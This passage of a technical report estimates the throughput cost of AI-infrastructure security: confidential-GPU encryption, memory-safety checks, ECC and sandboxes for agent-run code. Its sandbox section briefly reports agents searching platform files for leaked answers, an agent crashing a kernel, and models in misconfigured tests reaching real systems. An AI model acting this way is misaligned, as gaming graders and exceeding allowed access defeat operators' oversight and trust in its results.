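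These results depend on the card's encryption hardware handling the traffic. In *RDMA Encryption on BlueField-3*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user configured an NVIDIA BlueField-3 DPU to do the IPsec encryption. RDMA bandwidth and latency became much worse, and the user could still see unencrypted messages on the card's processors. The user had followed NVIDIA's instructions and was at least the second person to report the problem. NVIDIA replied with a list of documentation pages but did not identify a cause.

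The thread gives no figures, and data that was unencrypted at that point in the card may still have been encrypted before it left. Operators should still check both the throughput and the packets on the cable after they switch encryption on, since a faulty setup could reduce throughput without protecting anything.

Inavolu and Hasan address the risk that a job may be assigned to a server whose network card cannot encrypt. Their software reports to Kubernetes, a widely used system for assigning jobs to servers, which cards support MACsec, so that a job can request one. They demonstrated encrypted transfers between two servers but published no throughput figures. Their RDMA also ran in software on the DPU, so its speed would be a poor guide to the speed of cards that handle RDMA in hardware.

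### No direct path between the GPU and the network

On an unprotected server, the network card can read and write GPU memory directly, without copying the data through CPU memory. NVIDIA calls this GPUDirect RDMA, and its *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client* describes how it is used with both InfiniBand and RoCE.

Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, the direct path between the network card and GPU memory. The card is outside the protected areas of the CPU and GPU, so the GPU's firewall keeps it out of protected memory, and it has no keys for the data that the GPU encrypts. NVIDIA's operations guide lists GPUDirect RDMA as unsupported. The release notes for driver 580 list it as incompatible with confidential mode, in a separate list from the features that a future release might add.

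Asad and Grunseid explain that data has to travel from the GPU through both CPUs to the other GPU. If the data is to stay protected throughout, the route has these steps:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and writes it to a bounce buffer.
2. The CPU decrypts it into the private memory of the confidential virtual machine.
3. The CPU encrypts it again with a key that the other server also holds, and puts it in shared memory.
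4. The network card sends it, and the other server carries out the same steps in reverse.

Encrypted copies between CPU and GPU limit the transfer speed. A 400 Gbit/s network card can carry 50 GB/s, while Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s for encrypted copies to one B200. A 1.1 GB KV cache would take 22 ms to send directly and at least 108 ms to send through the CPU. Using several contexts could narrow the gap, since Yin and Wang reached 34 GB/s to a B300 that way.

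Such a delay could greatly reduce the throughput of a job that runs on many servers. If the job spends 20% of each unprotected step waiting for transfers between servers, and the detour makes those transfers take five times as long, the step takes 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as long. Throughput falls by 44%, compared with less than 0.2% for MACsec in the earlier example.

These are estimates, because no one has published a measurement of how much throughput a large cluster loses when it encrypts the links between its servers. Neither Asad and Grunseid nor Yin and Wang tested transfers between servers. The network studies tested individual cards and small setups without confidential GPUs.

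For now, operators can avoid the detour by keeping each copy of a model within one server, so that only prompts and answers cross the network. This works for models that fit on eight GPUs, but it rules out running prefill and decode on separate servers, as well as training jobs that need thousands of GPUs. NVIDIA advertises one protected area across all 72 GPUs of its next-generation Vera Rubin rack, which would relax the limit.

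TDISP could restore the direct path by letting both the GPU and the network card join the confidential virtual machine. According to Gu and colleagues, it works with two other standards, one that checks each device's identity and one that encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. The CPU and GPU must both support TDISP, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. For direct transfers, the network card must support it too. Asad and Grunseid reported in June 2026 that hardware and driver support for TDISP was not yet available on their B200 system.

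## How much slower is training on confidential GPUs?

In tests on eight GPUs in one server, confidential mode reduced training throughput by 10 to 32%. A university study reported losses of up to 99%, but it imitated the encryption with its own, much slower software. No published test covers several servers, so the slowdown for the largest training runs is unknown.

### Why training depends on the links between GPUs

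The GPUs in a training job have to exchange data at every step. In data parallelism they exchange gradients, and in tensor parallelism they exchange activations (the intermediate results of each layer).

A larger batch reduces the share of each training step spent on gradient traffic. There is one gradient per weight, so the volume of gradients depends on the size of the model, and doubling the batch doubles the arithmetic without adding gradient traffic. Activation traffic does grow with the batch, so its share of the step stays about the same.

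Traffic between CPU and GPU usually matters less, because the CPU sends each batch only once and a batch of text is small. Batches of images are larger. Lee and colleagues estimated that CPU encryption took 8.6% of the time in each protected step when they trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, on 1,024 images per GPU. NVIDIA advises operators with large inputs to check whether the encrypted link can deliver data fast enough to keep the GPU busy.

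### Encryption in a ring all-reduce

In every step of a ring all-reduce, each GPU sends one chunk of gradients and receives another. If the links are encrypted, it has to encrypt the chunk it sends and decrypt the chunk it receives. It must do so even in the second half of the process, when the GPUs only pass finished sums around the ring and the numbers no longer change. Over the 2(N − 1) steps for N GPUs, each GPU therefore carries out 4(N − 1) encryptions and decryptions:

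| GPUs in the ring | Steps | Encryptions and decryptions per GPU | Data sent per GPU, as a multiple of the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 14 | 28 | 1.75 |
| 1,024 | 2,046 | 4,092 | 2.00 |

With more GPUs, the number of operations keeps growing, but the amount of data levels off because the chunks become smaller. Encryption overhead therefore rises steeply only if each operation has a large fixed overhead.

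The training library PyTorch also splits the gradients into buckets before the all-reduce. It starts an all-reduce as soon as a bucket is full, while the GPUs are still computing the remaining gradients. On an unprotected server, most of the communication therefore overlaps with computation. With k buckets, each GPU performs 4k(N − 1) encryptions and decryptions per training step. On four GPUs, Lee and colleagues counted 5 all-reduces for ResNet-50, which means 60 operations per GPU, and 142 for the language model GPT-2-XL, which means 1,704.

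### The University of Southern California study

Lee and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, measured the time per training step for two ResNets, two versions of the language model BERT and two of GPT-2. Hopper GPUs do not encrypt NVLink, and NVIDIA had not released drivers for the multi-GPU protection the researchers wanted to study. They therefore wrote their own GPU programs to encrypt, decrypt and check the gradients, and added these to ordinary training.

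On two GPUs, the slowdown factor ranged from 1.97 for ResNet-50 to 16.78 for GPT-2 Large. On four GPUs, it ranged from 3.29 to 42.36, and was 41.64 for GPT-2-XL. The reported four-GPU average of 8.68 must be a geometric mean, since the ordinary mean of the six factors would be at least 16. On eight GPUs, the average rose to 16 and the GPT-2-XL factor rose to 81.8. The averages correspond to throughput losses of 88% on four GPUs and 94% on eight.

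GPT-2 did badly partly because its gradients filled so many buckets, and partly because each GPU had only enough memory for one example per step, so it had little arithmetic to do between exchanges.

The researchers then made the buckets larger, so that each GPU encrypted fewer, larger chunks. The total overhead is the number of transfers multiplied by the overhead of each. The table shows the effect of larger buckets on GPT-2-XL.

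| Bucket setting | Data per transfer | Transfers per step | Encryption cost per transfer | Total encryption cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 44 MB | 145 | 1.00 | 145 |
| 100 MB | 123 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 53 |
| 200 MB | 246 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 32 |
| 400 MB | 430 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 14 |
| 800 MB | 861 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 22 |

A transfer with ten times as much data took only 1.6 times as long to encrypt, so each operation had a high fixed overhead. With the 400 MB setting, GPT-2-XL slowed by a factor of 1.62 on two GPUs and 3.03 on four, equivalent to throughput losses of 38% and 67%. Larger buckets also make the GPUs start sending later, so they can overlap less of their communication with computation.

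Larger buckets clearly help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the published figures do not fully agree. The researchers report that they made protected training on four GPUs 7.31 times as fast. That would reduce the slowdown from a factor of 41.64 to 5.7, not 3.03, and leave an 82% loss of throughput. The row for 400 MB also looks wrong, since its nine transfers of 430 MB total 3.9 GB, while every other row totals 6.0 to 6.9 GB.

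Fully sharded data parallelism also reduces the number of exchanges. Each GPU stores only part of the weights and collects the rest when it needs them. On two GPUs, this method needed five exchanges per step for GPT-2-XL, and encryption made training take 21% longer, a throughput loss of 17%. Each GPU performed about 10 encryptions and decryptions per step, compared with 568 for ordinary data parallelism with default buckets.

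### Why the emulated losses are too high

Lee and colleagues checked their encryption programs against a real H100 in confidential mode. Training times with the programs differed from those on the H100 by 13 to 16% for the ResNets and by about 1.3% on average for the language models. But the check used a single GPU, so it tested the traffic between CPU and GPU but not the traffic between GPUs, which caused nearly all of the slowdown.

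GPUs are poorly suited to computing the AES-GCM tag, which depends on a long chain of calculations that each need the result of the one before. The researchers split the chain into many shorter ones to run them in parallel, but their results still imply very slow encryption. An unprotected step took at least 0.2 seconds, so a slowdown factor of 41.64 means at least 8.1 extra seconds. Divided among 1,704 operations, that is about 4.8 milliseconds to encrypt or decrypt each 11 MB chunk.

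Blackwell GPUs do this work in dedicated hardware. The NVLink figures Asad and Grunseid measured on B200s imply that confidential mode adds only about 13 microseconds to the transfer of such a chunk, for encryption and decryption combined. GPT-2-XL on four GPUs needs 852 transfers per training step (142 all-reduces of six transfers each), so each training step would take about 11 milliseconds longer. That adds about 5% to a 0.2-second step, even if none of the extra time overlaps with computation.

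The study's slowdown factors therefore show how much software encryption on the GPU would slow training, and they are a poor guide to current hardware, though the count of operations still applies. Most of the 13 microseconds is also a fixed delay, so larger buckets should help on Blackwell too, but they could save only a few percent there.

### Measurements in real confidential mode

Two companies have published training results from servers with eight GPUs in NVIDIA's confidential mode. Verma and Drean fine-tuned existing models, training them further on new data. They tested full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Asad and Grunseid trained two in-house models with Megatron, NVIDIA's library for training large models. They tested one of the models in both 16-bit (bf16) and 8-bit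 (FP8) number formats.

| Measured by | GPUs | Training job | Slowdown factor | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 1.22 | 18.0% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 1.48 | 32.3% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 1.27 | 21.0% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 1.42 | 29.7% |
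| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | 41B model, bf16 | 1.13 | 11.7% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | 41B model, FP8 | 1.24 | 19.4% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | 43B mixture of experts | 1.11 | 10.0% |

At these rates, a job that takes ten hours without protection would take between 11 and 15 hours with it.

Verma and Drean ran each job once per mode and took the median throughput over roughly 80 to 100 steps after a warm-up. Asad and Grunseid published one step time per mode. Their inference tests varied by about 2 percentage points. Losses of this size are well above that variation, but a gap of two or three points between two rows may be due to chance.

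### Why LoRA loses more

LoRA lost more throughput than full fine-tuning on both servers, even though it updates far fewer weights and so its GPUs exchange much smaller gradients. This suggests that encrypting gradients is not the main cause of the slowdown.

Verma and Drean attribute this to overhead that stays about the same in every step, such as launching kernels and coordinating the GPUs. LoRA does less arithmetic per step, so the same overhead takes up a larger share of the time.

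A rough calculation supports them. Full fine-tuning spends about half of the backward pass, or a third of the whole step, computing weight gradients. LoRA can skip nearly all of that work, so a step should take about two-thirds as long. If the overhead added the same amount of time to each step, the losses measured for full fine-tuning would rise to 29% for Llama and 25% for Gemma. The measured losses with LoRA were 30% and 32%, so the estimate fits Llama well. Gemma must have had some further overhead, perhaps because the adapters add many small kernels that the CPU has to launch separately.

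Fixed overhead also slowed smaller models proportionally more in an older test of a different chip. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes a confidential mode for an AI chip from the British company Graphcore. For training on a single chip, the overhead was 58% with the smallest ResNet and 3% with the largest.

### Is encrypted traffic the whole cost?

Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the slowdown in their training runs to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Confidential training can also slow down for other reasons, since Verma and Drean found that Hopper H200 GPUs lost 18 to 32% of their throughput without encrypting NVLink.

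It is also doubtful that slower all-reduces explain the whole slowdown in the B200 runs. In bf16, confidential mode lengthened the step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. In Asad and Grunseid's own tests, an all-reduce took about 19% longer in confidential mode. For that to add 1.85 seconds, the unprotected GPUs would have had to spend about 10 seconds of each step waiting for all-reduces. The remaining 4 seconds would be too short for the arithmetic, because each GPU would have to perform about 2,200 trillion operations per second, and Yin and Wang measured less than 1,600 trillion for a large matrix multiplication on the newer B300.

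The loss of multicast could explain the gap. If the switch did the additions in the unprotected run but not in the protected one, each all-reduce would take about twice as long. Less than 2 seconds of all-reduces per step would then explain the whole slowdown. This explanation doesn't fit the mixture-of-experts model, which mostly uses all-to-all exchanges that gain little from multicast. Fixed delays for launches and exchanges are a more likely cause there.

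The FP8 result is also hard to explain by traffic alone. Asad and Grunseid argue that FP8 shortens the arithmetic but not the exchanges, so encryption takes up a larger share of a shorter step. But their unprotected FP8 step was longer than the bf16 step (14.5 seconds versus 13.95). Confidential mode also added more time in FP8 (3.5 seconds) than in bf16 (1.85 seconds), although by their account the traffic was the same.

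The extra delay probably comes from converting numbers to FP8. Asad and Grunseid used delayed scaling, which tracks the largest values in each layer and adjusts the number range to fit them. This takes many small kernels and exchanges, each of which could incur a fixed delay. They recommend bf16 for confidential training on eight GPUs, and their figures support that choice for this model, since FP8 was slower than bf16 even without protection.

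The different causes also help explain why the two companies' results differ. Asad and Grunseid's bf16 steps were long, so fixed delays made up a smaller share of each step, while fine-tuning steps are often short. The companies also used different models, training software and GPUs, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most.

### Training across many servers

NVIDIA markets confidential mode as protection for training data as well as for prompts and weights, but none of these tests used more than eight GPUs. The largest AI models are trained on many thousands, and the slowdown from confidential mode in a pretraining run of that size is unknown.

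Much of the slowdown would depend on traffic between servers. Because confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, gradients have to pass through the CPU. Lee and colleagues expect CPU encryption to become the main bottleneck once a job needs more than one server.

The slowdown would depend on the size of the job. Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters and splits each copy across the eight GPUs of one server. Each GPU then holds 17.5 GB of gradients and sends about 35 GB per step in a ring all-reduce between servers. This takes 0.7 seconds at the 50 GB/s of a 400 Gbit/s network card, but 3.5 seconds at the roughly 10 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured for encrypted copies.

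Suppose also that each GPU computes at 600 trillion operations per second, and that the transfers can overlap with the backward pass but not with the forward pass. The table leaves out all other overhead of confidential mode.

| GPUs | Tokens per step | Unprotected step | Confidential step | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 16 million | 10.9 s | 10.9 s | 0% |
| 1,024 | 4 million | 2.7 s | 4.4 s | 38% |
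| 4,096 | 4 million | 0.9 s | 3.7 s | 75% |

With 16 million tokens per step, the backward pass takes 7.3 seconds, long enough for even the slow transfer to finish while it runs. With 4 million tokens it takes 1.8 seconds, and the GPUs have to wait for the transfer. Quadrupling the number of GPUs shortens the computation but not the transfer, so the throughput loss doubles.

If a company adds GPUs to finish the same training steps sooner, the throughput loss from confidential computing grows. If it also enlarges the batch so that each GPU has as much work as before, the loss from gradient traffic stays about the same. Companies cannot enlarge the batch indefinitely, because beyond some size the extra examples in each step improve the model less.

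Fixed delays also grow with the number of servers. A ring of 128 servers needs 254 steps for each all-reduce, while a branching tree needs only about seven steps to pass the sums up and seven to pass them back down. In Lee and colleagues' emulation, training took 1.81 times as long with a tree as with a ring on average, because the GPUs in the middle of the tree had to decrypt data from two others before passing anything on. That test was small, though, and a tree saves more steps as the number of servers grows.

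Faster copies would considerably reduce the estimated loss. Yin and Wang copied data to a B300 at 34 GB/s by using several contexts. If training software could sustain that rate in both directions, the transfer would take about 1 second. The loss would then disappear for 1,024 GPUs with 4 million tokens per step, and fall from 75% to about 26% for 4,096 GPUs.

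## What do memory-safe languages and memory checks cost?

Encryption protects data from someone who controls the host or taps a link, but not from an attacker who takes over a program inside the protected area. Attackers often do this by exploiting memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. Google found that basic checks against these errors reduced performance by about 0.3% on ordinary processors. Checks added to existing GPU code make it about 13% slower. A new compiler and several proposed hardware designs nearly remove that slowdown.

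### Memory errors and where they occur

An out-of-bounds access reads or writes outside the block of memory a program has reserved. If a program reserves space for 100 numbers and writes a 101st, it may overwrite whatever is stored after the block. A use after free occurs when a program gives up a block but keeps using its old address, which may now hold another user's data. C and C++ don't check for either error, and *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (2026) explains that CUDA also skips the checks for speed.

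An attacker who triggers such an error with a crafted input may be able to read secrets or run commands. Google (2024) attributes 40% of the memory-safety exploits seen in real attacks over the past decade to out-of-bounds errors and similar faults.

AI systems have several exposed parts:

- **Drivers** run with high privileges. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* describes an attack that uses memory errors in NVIDIA's driver to take over the whole machine.
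- **Communication libraries** such as NCCL accept data from other GPUs and servers.
- **Serving engines** such as vLLM are mostly in Python, which is memory-safe, but they call C++ and CUDA code to process prompts.
- **Model-file parsers** read files that may come from strangers, and a false length in a file can lead to an out-of-bounds access.
- **GPU code** handles the weights, the KV cache and users' data.

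GPUs catch only some of these errors by themselves. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Securing GPU via Region-based Bounds Checking*, wrote past the end of a small buffer on an NVIDIA GPU. Writes that stayed within the 512 bytes set aside for the buffer did no harm. Writes beyond those 512 bytes but within the same 2 MB region silently changed other data. The GPU stopped the program only when a write left that region.

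Engineers mainly deal with memory errors by writing new code in a memory-safe language such as Rust, adding checks to existing C++ and CUDA code, or building the checks into hardware.

### Checks in processor code

Google has made a hardened version of libc++, a standard library for C++, the default across its server systems, including parts of Search, Gmail and YouTube. This version checks the bounds of common data structures. It reduced performance by an average of 0.30%, down from 0.35% before Google removed one unnecessary check. At 0.30%, a service with 10,000 servers needs about 30 more.

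These checks add little overhead partly because they are limited. They do not cover code that bypasses the library's data structures, and bounds checks alone do not prevent use after free. More thorough software checks can slow programs far more. *Let-Me-In* (Lee, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports that Baggy Bounds Checking, an older research design, made a standard set of CPU benchmarks 72% slower.

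Rust prevents most use-after-free errors without slowing the program. Its compiler tracks which part of the program owns each piece of data and rejects code that could use the data after it is freed. Rust still checks bounds at run time unless the compiler can prove the checks unnecessary.

Switching to Rust can even make code faster. *Bridging the Vendor Gap* (2026) compared Rust and C++ versions of twelve processor functions from a physics library, and the Rust versions took 37% as long on average. The largest gains came from simple sums and products, where the compiler could use instructions that process several numbers at once. Several other functions ran at about the same speed in both languages. The gains therefore come from better compiled code rather than from memory safety, but Rust's bounds checks did not cancel them out.

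### When processor checks affect AI throughput

Checks on the CPU reduce throughput only if the GPU has to wait for the CPU. Suppose a decode step takes the GPU 20 ms, and the CPU spends 5 ms of that time preparing the next step. If checks make the CPU's code 0.3% slower, the preparation takes 5.015 ms and the GPU still doesn't wait. Even if the CPU and GPU work didn't overlap at all, the step would grow only from 25 to 25.015 ms, reducing throughput by 0.06%.

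The CPU is more likely to hold up the GPU in three situations:

- It has to decode and crop many images for a training job.
- It has to turn very long prompts into tokens.
- It schedules many short steps for a small model.

Heavy checks could then reduce training throughput. Suppose the CPU prepares a training batch in 80 ms while the GPU works for 100 ms. If checks make preparation 72% slower, it takes 138 ms and throughput falls by 27%. With hardened libc++, preparation would take 80.24 ms and throughput would not change. An operator can often avoid the loss by preparing batches on more processor cores, which usually costs less than leaving GPUs idle.

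### Adding checks to existing GPU code

NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer adds checks to a compiled GPU program, but it is far too slow for production. *Let-Me-In* reports that programs took about 33 times as long with Compute Sanitizer's memory checker, though a table in the same paper gives a factor of 72.

The memory checker also misses many errors. Singh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* that it caught only 18 of 144 test errors (12.5%). It mainly detects access to memory that no program has reserved, so it often misses an access that lands in another block still in use. The tests cover many kinds of error without weighting them by frequency, so the share it catches in real programs may be higher or lower.

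Newer tools insert the checks more efficiently. NVIDIA's *cuCatch* (2023) adds them during compilation and made programs 19% slower on average. *CuSafe*, by Lu, Zhang and colleagues, slowed 44 programs by an average of 13% and used only 0.3% more memory. It stores the bounds next to each buffer and uses spare bits in the pointer (the stored address) to help find them. It runs on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs, and the test programs included Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The overhead for Llama 3 8B was below 15%, the most relevant figure for an operator who wants to check existing inference code today.

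*Guardian* (2024) describes narrower protection for customers who share a GPU. This protection forces every address into the customer's own part of memory, but it does not stop a program from damaging its own data. It was 4.84% slower than NVIDIA's usual sharing software.

Developers can also use memory checks only during testing. Users then experience no slowdown, but errors that the tests miss remain in the released program. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, 2026) combines the checks with fuzzing, which runs a program on many unusual inputs.

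### Building checks into the GPU

GPUs can hide much of the delay from a check by switching to another group of threads when one is waiting for memory. *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 GPU functions, mostly from scientific computing, and found that only about 6% of instructions accessed the GPU's main memory. Each function also used fewer than eight blocks of memory at a time, so a very small cache could hold the blocks' bounds.

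Three hardware designs use these properties in different ways:

- **GPUShield**, the design by Lee, Kim and colleagues, gives each buffer a number and stores it in spare bits of the pointer. The hardware uses the number to look up the buffer's bounds, and it checks a whole group of threads at once.
- **LMI**, the design in *Let-Me-In*, rounds each buffer up to a power of two and stores its size in the pointer. For a 256-byte buffer, only the last eight bits of the address may change. If a calculation changes any other address bit, the hardware marks the pointer as invalid without having to look anything up.
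- **GPUArmor**, from NVIDIA, keeps a table with the address and size of each block. The compiler adds an instruction that finds the right entry and another that checks each access, and the eight-entry cache avoids most searches.

The table compares their speed with that of the software tools.

| Design | Type | Tested on | Extra time | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cuCatch | Software | GPUs | 19% | 16% |
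| CuSafe | Software | GPUs | 13% | 12% |
| Guardian | Software | GPUs | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| GPUArmor | Hardware and compiler | Simulator | 8% | 7% |
| GPUArmor without recompiling | Hardware | Simulator | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| GPUShield | Hardware and compiler | Simulator | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| LMI | Hardware and compiler | Simulator | 0.2% | 0.2% |

These averages come from different programs, so small gaps between them mean little. When Ibn Ziad and colleagues ran cuCatch on their own 28 functions in the simulator, it added 36% instead of 19%. Some programs also slow down much more than average under GPUShield. In the simulations for *Let-Me-In*, GPUShield added 24% to LSTM, an older type of neural network for text and other sequences, while LMI added almost nothing.

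The measured slowdown also depends on the baseline. An earlier version of *GPUArmor* (2025) reported only 2.3% extra running time, because it compared the protected program with one that already contained the new instructions but ignored them. The 2026 version compares it with the original program and reports 8%. About 6 points of this come from the added instructions interfering with the compiler's usual optimisations and 2 from the checks themselves, so better compilers could recover most of the loss.

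GPUArmor can also run without recompiling, but some of its protection then depends on chance. It randomly gives each block one of 126 tags and puts the same tag in the block's pointers. A stray pointer into another block has a 1 in 126 chance of carrying the right tag. An attacker who can keep retrying, for instance because the server restarts after each crash, would probably succeed eventually.

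Rounding in LMI can waste memory. A 33 GB buffer would take up 64 GB, which would be a serious problem on a server that fills its GPU with weights and KV cache. *Let-Me-In* found little waste in its test programs, most of which were much smaller than today's language models.

Ibn Ziad and colleagues also point out that GPUArmor, like other such designs, does not detect errors inside a large block of memory that a program divides up itself. This limitation particularly affects AI software because PyTorch and vLLM manage much of their GPU memory this way. If a faulty function read the wrong part of a shared KV cache, it could expose another user's conversation, and the check would not detect the error because the read stayed inside the block.

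### Rust on the GPU

Rust's rules are hard to apply to GPU code. Rust normally lets only one part of a program change a piece of data at a time, but thousands of GPU threads may write to the same array at once. The older tool rust-cuda therefore requires every GPU function to use "unsafe" code, where the compiler does not enforce all the rules (Drehwald, Domínguez and colleagues, 2026, *GPU Offload in Rust*).

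Newer tools divide the output array into separate pieces and give each piece to one thread or group of threads. Drehwald and colleagues built such a system into the Rust compiler for NVIDIA and AMD GPUs and report speeds competitive with hand-optimised code.

Elibol, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU*, present a similar system from NVIDIA and Hugging Face called cuTile Rust. At first, bounds checks added 17 to 22% to the time for matrix multiplication and attention. The researchers then changed where the checks happen:

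1. If the compiler can prove that an access is always valid, it removes the check.
2. If the answer depends only on the sizes of the arrays, the CPU checks them once before it launches the function.
3. If a check has to stay on the GPU, the compiler moves it out of the repeated loop where possible.

After these changes, both functions ran about as fast as versions without checks. Matrix multiplication on a B200 reached 98% of the speed of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library. A Python version of the same system was about as fast, so the 2% gap is probably not due to Rust's safety rules.

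An inference engine built with cuTile Rust generated 82 tokens per second with Qwen3-32B on a B200, about the same as vLLM and SGLang. This test used one request at a time, when memory speed limits the GPU and extra instructions add little time. Larger batches would be a harder test, although the matrix multiplication result suggests that the checks would cause little slowdown there too.

The protection is incomplete because three of the engine's 25 GPU functions needed a few lines of unsafe code, and Rust programs can call libraries such as cuBLAS, whose internal code the Rust compiler cannot check. Programmers also have to rewrite existing CUDA functions to get the protection, so the main burden is likely to be their time.

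### Error-correcting memory

Bounds checks and safe languages cannot prevent a Rowhammer attack, which changes bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows. The main defence is error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits to detect and repair changes.

On the RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory, ECC is optional and off by default. *GPUHammer* (2025) found that turning it on used 6.5% of the memory, reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and made machine-learning programs 3 to 10% slower. Losing about 3 GB of the card's 48 GB would leave an inference server less room for its KV cache, which could force smaller batches and reduce throughput further. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud providers rented out such GPUs with ECC off by default.

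Operators of large AI clusters usually cannot turn off error correction (ECC), because it is built into the memory chips of their GPUs. This is true of both HBM3, which most Hopper GPUs use, and HBM3e, which the B200 and B300 use. Any slowdown from ECC is therefore already included in both the protected and the unprotected results for these GPUs. ECC does not provide complete protection, however, and *GPUThor* (2026) describes an attack on GPUs with ECC enabled.

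### Proving code safe in advance

Formal verification avoids most run-time checks by proving mathematically, before release, that a program cannot make certain errors. The proof adds no work when the program runs. It can also make a program faster by showing that existing checks are unnecessary and can be removed, as the cuTile Rust compiler does on a small scale.

Such proofs have traditionally taken too much expert work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI models to greatly reduce this work by writing the proofs, so developers could verify much more software.

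Kleppmann also explains that people can rely on proofs from a model that sometimes makes mistakes, because a small, separately verified program checks every proof and rejects invalid ones. The model can then try again.

A proof covers only the specified property and conditions. For example, a proof might rule out memory errors in a library only for single-threaded programs and inputs up to a fixed size. A serving engine runs many threads and accepts very long prompts, so this proof would not be enough to replace the engine's run-time checks.

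## What does it cost to isolate running code and customers who share hardware?

AI agents usually run the code they write before anyone has reviewed it, so operators confine that code in sandboxes. Memory checks aren't enough, because they stop attackers from taking over a trusted program but don't help when the program itself can't be trusted. Sandboxes take little GPU time if they are ready when the model needs them, but in one training setup, slow start-up took up 15% of each step. Operators also have to separate customers who share an inference server, which can reduce throughput more because customers can no longer reuse each other's cached prompts and operators can assign some confidential GPUs only in groups of fixed size.

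### Code that models write and run

An agent product, such as a coding assistant, runs the model's commands in a sandbox and returns the output to the model. Reinforcement learning needs far more sandboxes because the model attempts many tasks during training. Each attempt is called a rollout, and the system adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for programming tasks at Amazon. In each rollout, the model edits files and runs commands in its own sandbox. A second sandbox then runs tests to grade the result. The company created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks.

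Even ordinary mistakes can do damage. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent at DeepSeek searched every file on its system and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system. Other agents looked for leaked answers in the platform's files. In 2026, several AI companies also disclosed that models in misconfigured tests had reached real systems.

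### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

Operators mostly use these kinds of sandbox:

- **Containers** are groups of ordinary processes. The kernel gives each group its own view of files and network connections, and limits its CPU time and memory. All containers on a machine share one kernel, so a single kernel flaw can let code escape and reach everything else on the machine.
- **gVisor**, from Google, places a second kernel between the program and the host. Programs ask the kernel for services, such as opening a file, through system calls. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) explains that a part of gVisor called the Sentry intercepts most of these calls and handles them itself, while a separate process, the Gofer, handles files. The program therefore reaches much less of the host kernel.
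- **Small virtual machines**, or microVMs, each have their own Linux kernel and a few virtual devices. Firecracker and Kata Containers work this way. Code that takes over the kernel inside a microVM still has to break through the virtual machine's boundary, which *Aquifer* (2026) describes as much smaller and more stable than the interface of a shared kernel.

Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, compared all of them on one machine. Both work at Edera, which sells a competing sandbox.

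| Test | Docker container | gVisor | Kata | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, files already on the machine | 0.57 s | 0.68 s | 1.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Speed of pure computation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Time to compile the Linux kernel, Docker = 1 | 1 | 1.7–2.6 | 1.6–2.2 | Did not run |

The last row gives ranges because Moore and Zenla compare the other systems only with their own product, and "59% faster" can mean 59% more speed or 59% less time. They attribute Firecracker's slow computation to poor use of its four virtual processors. Kata ran at full speed, so not all microVMs have this slowdown.

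Other sources report much shorter start-up times for Firecracker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that microVMs from the sandbox company E2B start in under 200 milliseconds. That figure covers only the virtual machine, while Moore and Zenla also counted the time to start a container inside it.

gVisor slows down programs that make many system calls. *SysComb* (2026) timed a very simple system call at 166 nanoseconds without interception and at 2.7 to 12 microseconds when a separate monitoring program intercepted it. The test did not include gVisor itself, but its method is similar. At these speeds, a program that makes 10,000 calls per second would take about 2.5 to 12% longer, while one that makes 100 would barely slow down. In a microVM, the guest kernel handles most system calls directly, and Moore and Zenla found them faster in Kata and Firecracker than in Docker.

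File and network access are also slower in gVisor. *Caging the Agents* (2026) found that, in a healthcare company's agent system, gVisor made sequential file reads 20 to 40% slower and added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection. Calls to the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so users would hardly notice the difference. The slowdown was far greater in Moore and Zenla's web server test, which took 220 milliseconds with gVisor and 15 with Docker.

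According to *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025), gVisor translates each memory address twice, once for the program and once for the Sentry, which slows memory allocation. Firecracker is slow when it first allocates memory but does not need to request that memory from the host again.

### Do slower commands slow the GPUs?

Most sandboxes spend most of their time waiting for the model. In the Amazon runs that Yan and colleagues sampled, waiting took up 74 to 91% of a sandbox's lifetime. If a stronger sandbox made everything else take 30% longer, each rollout would take about 3 to 8% longer.

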